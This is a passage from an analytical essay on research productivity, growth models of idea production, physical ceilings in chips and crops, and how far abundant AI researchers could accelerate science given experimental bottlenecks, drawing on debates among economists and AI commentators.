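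The Association for Human Mathematics went further than the medallists and condemned OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson calls this position untenable. He argues that anyone may solve open problems, and that the group gives no reason why holding back would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers. But like the medallists, he wants human understanding to stay at the centre of the field. He reasons that people who understand the ideas in the 372 results could use them for new purposes.

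Knowing that a statement is true can be useful even before anyone understands why. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

Understanding has also followed quickly in some cases. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October experts had worked through the proof about the zeros that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI lists five papers that built on a geometry result its model had found in May. These cases suggest that a solution can be a good starting point for understanding, though the medallists are right that the two aren't the same.

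### Checking, reading and choosing questions

Checking a proof takes little work once it is written in Lean, but only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted a Lean version of it, but nobody had checked this for the October results by 10 October.

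Reading is much slower. At 20 pages a day, a mathematician would need 50 working years to read 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon.

AI may also make papers easier to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October. In messages that Aaronson published, she calls the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra for two key properties of the construction, it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. This is only one case, and finding the right statement in a paper still falls short of understanding why it is true.

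It's less clear whether good questions have become scarce. Moshkovitz imagines a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could check and develop those ideas. Moshkovitz may be right, but the best-known results of 2026 all answered questions mathematicians had already posed, so they don't show whether AI can choose good questions itself.

### From mathematics to AI research

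In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it improved at mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

Yudkowsky suggests that the progress might carry over beyond mathematics, because he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can test conclusively, including whether a change improves an AI system.

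Williams is less sure that the ability extends far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted in November.

The physics results are some evidence that the skill extends beyond formal proofs, but those problems also had definite answers. Patel's inference is most convincing for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as finding a faster algorithm for a known calculation. It is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only by training a large model. OpenAI could afford to fail on nine problems out of ten in October because each attempt cost at most about $1,000. If each attempt required a $1 million training run, each success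 would cost about $11 million at the same success rate.

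## Whether rising costs imply a ceiling

Research can keep getting more expensive without progress ever ending. A field can keep up its pace by spending more on each advance, as chipmakers did for decades, but progress slows if research effort stays constant. The claim that there is a ceiling is much stronger, because it means that no amount of effort can take a field past a certain level. Falling research productivity is good evidence that costs are rising, but in Jones's growth equation rising costs never produce a ceiling.

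### Slowing without stopping

Suppose research effort stays constant. The term S^λ in the equation is then constant too, so duplication does not affect the argument, and a single number E can stand for effort:

growth of A = α × A^(−β) × E

Multiply both sides by β × A^β. On the left, β times the growth rate of A is the growth rate of A^β, and multiplying that by A^β gives the amount A^β gains each year. So

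yearly increase in A^β = α × β × E

The right side of the equation is constant over time, so A^β rises in a straight line. As long as β is above zero, A also rises forever, but at a shrinking percentage rate.

In the invented field from earlier, β is 2 and growth starts at 2 percent a year. If the field's level starts at 100, the square of that level starts at 10,000 and rises by 400 a year. The level reaches 200, whose square is 40,000, after 75 years, and takes another 300 years to reach 400. Each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, or 2^β times in general. Growth falls to 1 percent after 25 years and to 0.5 percent after 75, but never reaches zero.

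Research effort will probably keep growing, but more slowly. Jones calculates how fast an economy would adjust if it were growing at 2 percent a year but its research effort could sustain only 1 percent in the long run. Growth would fall to 1.5 percent in about 14 years with a β of 3, and in about 200 years with a β of 0.2.

### How much longer each doubling takes

The table applies the constant-effort equation to three fields, starting from their average past growth of 35, 1.6 and 1.4 percent a year. The corn estimate counts research on crop protection as well as seeds.

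| Field | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Next doubling | The one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| US economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as long | about 150 years | about 1,300 years |
| Corn | 4.5 | 23 times as long | about 340 years | about 7,800 years |

The published study gives 3.1 for the US economy. The 2017 draft gave 3.4, which would make each doubling take about 10 times as long as the last.

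Small changes in β make a big difference to these projections. When Bloom and colleagues tried other wage series, β fell to about 2.5 for the economy and 3.7 for corn. Each doubling would then take about 6 times as long as the last for the economy and about 13 times as long for corn. At Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 0.9, which allows for less able researchers, the economy's next doubling would take about 60 years instead of 150.

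The statistical uncertainty is larger still. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) fits the equation to the same US data with both β and λ free to vary. Its best estimate of β is 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5. Productivity and research effort rose together steadily, with a correlation of 0.97, which makes the two parameters almost impossible to estimate separately. By the paper's calculation, 67 years of data contain about as much information on each parameter as three independent observations. The ratio of λ to β is estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25.

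The data do not even firmly establish that research effort affects productivity growth. *Estimating Idea Production* could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference. There are good reasons outside the data to think that research matters, but the projections in the table depend on those reasons.

Cotton shows the danger of projecting the equation too far. Bloom and colleagues estimated its β at −0.9 when they included crop protection. Taken literally, that value implies that each doubling of cotton yields would take about half as long as the last, and that yields would become infinite within 80 years.

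The choice of measure also matters when comparing fields. Doubling the number of transistors in a given area makes each one only about 1.4 times narrower. If engineers measured progress by transistor width instead of count, the same history would give a β of 0.4. A doubling of transistor counts may also be worth far less to a user than a doubling of crop yields is to a farmer.

Still, the choice of measure can't easily explain such a wide gap between chips and corn. One plausible explanation is that chips began further from their physical limits than corn did. Features on early chips were around 40,000 silicon atoms wide, and engineers could shrink almost everything on the chip together. Corn breeders began with a plant that farmers had been improving for thousands of years, and a change that helps one part of a plant can harm another. Jones calls the differences between industries an underexplored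 question.

### Where new ideas come from

The growth equation describes how progress slows but not why. Economists have proposed several explanations, and only some of them allow a ceiling.

The simplest model is a fixed pool of discoveries, like a pond stocked with 100 fish. Progress stops once researchers have found them all. The blog Nintil applies this idea to each technological approach separately, comparing each approach to a mine that holds a finite amount of knowledge. Growth within one approach then follows an S-shaped curve, and continued progress depends on starting new approaches.

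In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum (1997) set out to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment rose sixfold. He modeled research as a search for rare improvements, in which researchers draw new techniques at random from a distribution of quality and a technique counts as an advance only if it beats the best one so far.

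If 999 techniques have come before, the next one has a one in 1,000 chance of being the best so far, because each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the best, whatever the distribution of their quality. Using the formula in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), 1,000 attempts produce about 7.5 record-breaking techniques on average, and a million produce only about 14.4. A steady flow of records therefore requires research effort to keep growing.

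How much each record improves on the last depends on how common exceptionally good techniques are, which is described by the tail of the distribution. The table gives the quality that one technique in 10, 1,000 or a million exceeds, which is roughly the best researchers would find after that many attempts. The scales differ between rows, so only the changes along each row matter.

| Distribution of quality | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
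|---|---|---|---|
| Thick tail (Pareto, with β of 3) | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Thin tail (exponential) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Maximum quality of 1 (uniform) | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution makes each new record, on average, the same percentage improvement over the last. With constant effort, the Pareto version of the model gives the straight-line rise in A^β, where β measures how thin the tail is. Progress also continues forever with an exponential tail, but it eventually becomes slower than under any fixed β. Progress has a ceiling only if techniques have a maximum quality, and even then researchers keep breaking records by ever smaller amounts.

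Research can also stop without reaching a ceiling, because nobody finds it worth paying for. In Kortum's 1994 model, a patent becomes more valuable as the economy grows, which compensates researchers for their falling chance of getting one. If population and skills stop growing, patents stop gaining value, and eventually nobody chooses to do research. Productivity then stops rising, even though better techniques remain to be found.

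Other economists start from the fact that many inventions combine older ones. The printing press, for example, brought together movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, possible combinations multiply so quickly that people never run short of them, so growth depends on how many they can develop into something useful.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) combines this idea with Kortum's search model. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. Forty ingredients give about a trillion, and each further ingredient doubles the number. Most are useless, but searching so many makes up for a thin tail. With an exponential tail, each added ingredient improves the best recipe by about the same amount, so steady percentage growth in the number of ingredients produces steady percentage growth in productivity.

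Adding ingredients at that pace still takes a growing number of researchers, so progress slows if their number stays constant. The model also assumes that researchers who add an ingredient learn the value of every recipe it makes possible. For the forty-first ingredient, that means about a trillion new recipes. Researchers could evaluate that many only if theory let them rule out most combinations without testing them.

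Patents offer a partial test of the two models. Kortum's predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas, each a large improvement, while Jones's predicts a rising flow of smaller ones. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits his model better. But these counts can also rise when researchers split the same work into more patents and papers. Jones cites a study of American patents in which the share based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. This shows that combinations are common, but not that they can sustain growth. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination might even crowd out fundamentally new ideas.

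| Explanation | With constant effort | Is there a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool of discoveries | Progress stops when the pool is empty | Yes |
| Kortum's search | Progress slows | Only if techniques have a maximum quality |
| Weitzman's combinations | Progress depends on how many ideas people can develop | No |
| Jones's combinations | Progress slows | Only if recipes have a maximum quality |

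Research can have a ceiling even when the number of possible combinations is enormous. If no recipe can exceed a certain quality, searching a trillion of them only brings researchers closer to that limit.

### Rescher and Horgan

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science would become ever more expensive but never finish. Scientists explore the most accessible parts of nature first, then need more powerful technology to reach higher energies or lower temperatures. Their answers also raise new questions. Rescher concluded that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of total effort. If a field with constant effort made ten such discoveries between its first year and its tenth, it would make the next ten by year 100 and another ten by year 1,000.

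The science journalist John Horgan took the opposite view in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that pure science had already made its greatest discoveries, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity, quantum mechanics and the big bang. He expected scientists to go on filling in details and finding applications, but thought that attempts to go deeper, such as string theory, would mostly produce untestable speculation.

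Rescher and Horgan could both be right in Kortum's model. The number of records grows with the logarithm of effort, as Rescher expected. If there is also a maximum quality, later records eventually improve too little on earlier ones to matter, much as Horgan expected. They disagree about how important future discoveries will be, which is hard to judge from a list of past discoveries. Two years after Horgan's book, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which almost nobody had predicted. But the finding extended the big bang theory rather than replacing it, so Horgan could reasonably count it as a detail.

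Rescher's argument has a practical weakness. If each major discovery in particle physics requires a much more expensive collider, governments will eventually stop building new ones, and to physicists that would look much like a ceiling.

### Physical and biological limits

Some fields have physical limits. Silicon atoms are about 0.24 nanometres apart, and the newest lithography machines can print features as small as 8 nanometres, or about 34 atoms wide. If features were one atom wide, the same area would hold about 1,100 times as many transistors, which is about ten more doublings. The practical limit will come sooner, because electrons leak through barriers only a few atoms thick.

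Ten doublings would take chipmakers 20 years at the old pace of one every two years, but at least a century at the 5 to 7 percent a year suggested by TSMC's latest step. Stacking transistors in layers can get around the limit on flat chips, but each extra layer adds manufacturing steps and heat, so stacking may not make transistors cheaper.

Photosynthesis limits crop yields. Corn can store at most about 6 percent of the energy in sunlight, and wheat, soybeans and cotton somewhat less. If a corn field reached that maximum all season and half of each plant's weight were grain, it would yield roughly 700 bushels an acre. The American average is about 180, so yields could double about twice before reaching that limit. Winners of yield contests have harvested more than 600 bushels an acre, though with far more care and expense than would make sense on an ordinary farm.

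The physical ceiling matters less for corn than for chips, even though corn has fewer doublings left. With a β of 4.5 and constant research effort, two more doublings of corn yields would take over 8,000 years, so the cost of research would hold breeders back long before the limits of photosynthesis did. Chips have a β of only 0.2, and starting from their old rate of growth, they would have gone through ten doublings in about 43 years with constant effort. Researchers reach the physical limit sooner in fields where further progress takes less effort.

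A limit on one technology need not apply to its replacement. An ordinary solar cell, made from a single light-absorbing material, can convert at most about a third of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Engineers have passed that limit by stacking materials that absorb different colours, and the best laboratory cells convert nearly half. Thermodynamics still prevents any solar cell from converting all of that energy. Food production could also avoid the limits of corn, for example by growing bacteria on hydrogen made with solar power, if the cost fell far enough.

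New technologies have raised many ceilings, but research productivity in the US economy as a whole still fell. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the few researchers who invent new kinds of product could be as productive as ever if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products. They think this unlikely, because they see no reason why a growing economy would keep the number of such inventors constant.

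### Could past data reveal a ceiling?

A simple way to add a ceiling to the growth equation is to multiply growth by the share of the ceiling that remains:

growth of A = α × A^(−β) × (1 − A/C) × E

Here C is the ceiling. When A is far below C, the new term is close to 1, so it has almost no effect. As A rises, the term makes research productivity fall faster, so fitting the original equation gives a higher β. The apparent β is the true β plus (A/C) / (1 − A/C).

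| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Amount added to β |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 |
| 10 percent | 0.11 |
| 50 percent | 1 |
| 90 percent | 9 |

The standard error of 2.5 on β for the US economy is too large to detect a distant ceiling. A ceiling would clearly stand out only if it added about 5 to β, which would not happen until the economy reached five sixths of its maximum productivity. The estimates are consistent both with a ceiling at twice today's productivity and with no ceiling at all.

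The data on chips are better, but there would be less time to notice a ceiling approaching. A quantity that doubles every two years takes only about six years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to five sixths. Decades of steady growth are therefore poor evidence that a ceiling is far away. The recent slowdown in transistor density could mean that chips are nearing a limit or that each improvement has become more expensive.

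Counting discoveries also does little to show whether a field has a ceiling, since in Kortum's model records arrive equally often with or without one. The size of the improvements is more informative, but improvements also shrink in a field with a thin tail and no maximum.

The underlying physics is a better guide to whether a ceiling exists than past trends. Engineers can calculate how many atoms fit across a transistor without knowing how much the industry spent on research. Nobody can make a similar calculation for science or the economy as a whole. A long period without progress is also weak evidence of a ceiling, because mathematicians had been stuck on some of their best-known problems for decades before AI solved them in 2026.

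## What many fast AI researchers would and would not speed up

Progress in most fields slows unless research effort keeps growing, and AI could make that effort grow much faster than it ever has. Sceptics doubt that the result would be an explosion of discovery. Their argument has three premises:

1. Steady progress has needed exponentially growing research effort.
2. AI researchers would add more effort of the same kind.
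3. Research also needs experiments, equipment and time, which can't grow as fast as the number of AI researchers.

If all three are true, a million times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of far less than a million. That conclusion is fairly safe, but progress could still be twice as fast or a thousand times as fast.

### The sceptics and their critics

The AI researcher François Chollet made an early version of the argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of random value and difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries that fits into a career. In his simulation, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that science advances linearly because exponentially growing resources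 only offset the growing difficulty, and that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless its computing power also kept growing exponentially.

Much of the model's conclusion follows from its assumption of a finite pool of discoveries, since any finite pool runs out. Chollet accepts that new paradigms open new pools, but assumes that paradigms get harder to find in the same way. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the measure. Life expectancy has risen roughly linearly, but incomes and transistor counts grew exponentially for decades. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello similarly replies that civilisation's growth has already become exponential.

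Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, relies more on the third premise. In a summary that Crivello quotes, Chollet argues that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions prevent self-improving systems from making exponential progress in practice.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that science has a "production-progress gap" (summarised in Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*). Scientists publish far more than they did a century ago, but measures of breakthroughs and disruption have flattened. AI will probably widen the gap if it helps scientists produce papers without removing the bottlenecks to discovery. The disruption measures are weak evidence, but this concern about AI doesn't depend on them. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million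 preprints in which researchers who adopted language models posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. The study also found an influx of manuscripts with more complex language and weaker substance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute MIRI. He now prefers to ask how much more powerful a thinking system becomes with more resources and further improvement. The history of science offers little evidence on that question. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Scientific stagnation*, points out that a genius today is smart in basically the same ways as a genius 1,500 years ago. Societies have added researchers but have never been able to redesign them, so the second premise may fail if AI researchers become much more capable than people. Gwern still considers diminishing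 returns one of the most plausible reasons a singularity might not happen.

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about transformative AI are mainly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technology. But calculation can help with parts of the dispute over what many fast AI researchers would speed up.

### What 100 times the effort buys

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept the first premise and still expect a huge acceleration. They estimate that 100 times the research effort over a year would be equivalent to speeding up research about 30 times. This follows from a λ of 0.75:

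100^0.75 ≈ 32

This value of λ comes from Bloom and colleagues, who chose it as an alternative assumption and did not measure it. If λ were 0.5, 100 times the effort would make research only 10 times as fast.

The speed-up also fades as the easier discoveries run out. In their model of the whole economy, β is 2.4, research effort normally grows by 4 percent a year, and productivity grows by 1.25 percent. If effort jumps 100-fold overnight and then returns to 4 percent growth, the first year brings about 22 years of ordinary progress, but the tenth brings fewer than four. The first ten years together bring about 83.

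MacAskill and Moorhouse expect effort to keep multiplying instead of jumping once. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches total human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. Their model then gives roughly three centuries of progress in ten years. A century of progress would take only about a 1,000-fold increase, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for the difficulty of doing experiments.

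These results come from applying the growth equation far outside the range of its evidence, as do the estimates of r for AI software. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try another curve, in which progress rises with the logarithm of effort. That could happen if researchers first divided up the work that is easy to share, then had to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. The table compares the two curves without accounting for the growing difficulty of discoveries.

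| Increase in effort | Speed-up with λ fixed at 0.75 | Speed-up on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10 million-fold | about 180,000 | 13 |

These curves differ so little for small increases in effort that it would be hard to tell them apart from past data. But on the logarithmic curve, 10 million times the effort gives only a 13-fold speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in that case, the argument for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially once discoveries also get harder.

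*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might progress beyond human level, responds to the first premise by comparing AI researchers with chip researchers. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. A company with capable AI researchers could run 18 times as many within hours by interrupting other work on its computers, or within weeks by installing more computers. The study therefore suggests that rising difficulty may slow progress only slightly.

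That is a good reason to think research labour could stop being scarce, but the value of the extra labour varies greatly between fields. With λ at 1, an 18-fold increase in effort eventually yields about 21 doublings for chips, where β is 0.2, but only 1.3 for the US economy, where β is 3.1. Genewein and colleagues limit their reply to the thinking part of research, so it doesn't answer the third premise.

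### Faster thinking or more copies

A company can use extra computing power to make each AI researcher think faster or to run more copies. Copies working in parallel may duplicate one another's work, while a single fast researcher can finish one step before choosing the next. If everything in a field, including the experiments, ran ten times as fast, the field would make ten years of progress in one year. With ten times as many researchers instead, it would make only 5.6 years of progress in that year at a λ of 0.75.

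Suppose a company has 100 times the computing power, speed costs no more than copies, and nobody has to wait for experiments.

| Use of the computing power | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| 100 times as many researchers | 32 |
| 10 times as many, each 10 times as fast | 56 |
| The same number, each 100 times as fast | 100 |

Thinking faster helps much less when experiments are slow. To a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment would feel like waiting more than three months. Extra copies of the researcher can plan and monitor different experiments at the same time if there are enough laboratories. They are also useful for large searches, such as OpenAI's attempt at about 4,000 mathematical problems.

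A more capable researcher may be worth more than either. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. But raising capability through hardware alone may require very large hardware improvements. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance.

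### Which causes of decline would AI copies share?

AI researchers could avoid much of the burden of knowledge. Each human researcher needs decades of education, but a company can train one model and copy it with everything it has learned, including its memories of earlier projects. A single AI can also know several fields well, which reduces the need for teams of specialists. People who want to check or use its work would still have to learn enough to follow it.

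Adding more AI researchers also need not lower their average ability, whereas Ekerdt and Wu estimate that hiring more human researchers did. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that λ could be closer to 1 for AI than for people.

Coordination is harder to predict. Copies can exchange far more information than people can, but they may also share the same blind spots. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of leading models from four companies that found correlations above 0.8 between pairs of models' errors in chemistry and physics. If the errors in separate estimates had a correlation of 0.8, averaging a million estimates would be no better than averaging 1.25 independent ones. Similar models could easily pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ, though making the same errors on test questions is different from choosing the same research topics.

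More copies of an AI researcher would not make the remaining discoveries easier or shorten official procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. The rules require 15 days' public notice of such a meeting.

### When experiments set the pace

If an experiment takes up 30 percent of a project's time and nobody can speed it up, instant reasoning would make the project at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. This is the same formula as for cheaper sequencing, with time in place of money.

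| Share of time spent on experiments | Reasoning 10 times as fast | Reasoning 100 times as fast | Instant reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30 percent | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 70 percent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse also use a figure of 30 percent, but for the share of research spending that doesn't go to labour. In their formula, extra reasoning can partly replace missing experiments. With physical inputs fixed, 100 times the reasoning makes progress 11 times as fast (100 to the power 0.7 × 0.75), and adding more always helps. In the table, more reasoning hardly helps once progress is about 3.3 times as fast. The disagreement is therefore more about whether reasoning can replace experiments than about the 30 percent figure.

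The limit in the table applies to one project. A field with ten times as many laboratories could run ten times as many projects at once, though some would duplicate others. Extra laboratories help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Researchers can raise the limit by choosing experiments better. If a team usually needs five experiments to get a useful result and AI reduces that to one, the same work takes 6 percent of the original time instead of 30. The limit rises from 3.3 to about 17.

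Some early evidence suggests that AI can help with this choice. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates himself, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. Neither of his worked in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are far too few to establish a success rate, and the company chose the example. Drugs that work in cells may also fail in patients.

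In another case from Google DeepMind, Co-Scientist took two days to suggest an explanation for how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out the same explanation. Having the suggestion early could have saved them years, but they would still have needed experiments to confirm it.

Simulation can replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to help in materials science, biochemistry, robotics and predicting how the body handles a drug. But a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of testing many more candidates, as with animal and cell models in drug research. Making a simulation accurate usually takes experimental data. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms or complex weather precisely over long periods.

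Robots can run more experiments at once and work through the night. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford scientist James Zou says that so far they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive, and even a perfect one would have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to react.

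MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. That is true of the average rate of progress across fields, but the benefits to people may be smaller. Suppose a household spends half its income on software and half on healthcare. If software became free and the household wanted no more of it, its income would buy only twice as much healthcare. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that rapid progress can shrink a sector's share of the economy. Farming now produces less than 1 percent of American output, partly because people didn't buy much more food as it became cheaper to grow.

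### How scientists use AI now

Scientists already report that testing is falling behind. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and MIT researchers, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

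Seven hours is a modest saving compared with the speed-ups in the models. In a 40-hour week, it means doing the same work in 33 hours, or about 21 percent faster. According to Hall, 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Losing a quarter of the saved time would cut the gain to about 15 percent.

The survey relied on scientists' own estimates, and its online recruitment may have attracted frequent AI users. It also did not measure the quality of the ideas in the backlog, though Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, suspects that many are worth considering (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

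A laboratory that can test only 20 ideas a year gains nothing from having 50 ideas instead of 25 unless it gets better at picking the best 20. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank the ideas. But about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most also reported broader research agendas.

AI use also remains concentrated in desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. In an accompanying survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, and scientists who sign up for its research plan are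 probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), examined 41.3 million published papers in the natural sciences. Castellacci and colleagues report its finding that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics by 4.63 percent and engagement between scientists by 22 percent, as work moved towards areas with plenty of data.

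The threefold difference in output probably overstates the effect of AI, because productive scientists with large teams may be more likely to adopt new tools. The narrowing is small, but it matters when AI adds many more researchers, because if they all prefer problems with plenty of data, they will duplicate more work and neglect other problems.

### Where reasoning helps most

Fields differ in how long researchers have to wait for results. The table ranks the cases from those where reasoning is the main limit on progress to those where it matters least. The order is a judgement based on the time and equipment that tests require.

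| Field | What AI researchers could do quickly | What would still limit progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theory of algorithms | Find proofs and check them by computer | Human understanding and the choice of questions |
| AI software | Write code, analyse results and design experiments | Computing power for training runs |
| Genome and protein analysis | Predict structures and find patterns in existing data | New data and tests of what proteins do |
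| Computer chips | Improve designs and simulate manufacturing | Factories, equipment and physical limits |
| Crops | Choose crosses and genetic changes | Growing seasons and field trials |
| New drugs | Choose targets and design molecules | Trials in people |
| Particle physics | Improve designs, theories and data analysis | Building colliders and collecting data |

AI software ranks second because its experiments run on computers, often at small scale. A shortage of computing power could lower its rank. Its progress will keep accelerating only if r stays above 1, the condition Eth and Davidson give.

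Chips rank only fourth despite their low β, because a better design still has to wait for a factory that can make it. Crop breeders face a similar delay, because a field trial takes a season even if a model can compare thousands of possible crosses in a day.

The ranking covers only speed, but in medicine AI could achieve more by improving the quality of research than by speeding it up. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, including 4 years of research before human trials, making that research instant would still leave 8 years, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast. Around 90 percent of drug candidates fail in human trials. If choosing better candidates raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

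Particle physicists have fewer ways to avoid waiting. Instant data analysis would not shorten the 7 to 10 years needed to build the FCC-ee collider, though a better accelerator design could make the machine after it smaller and cheaper.
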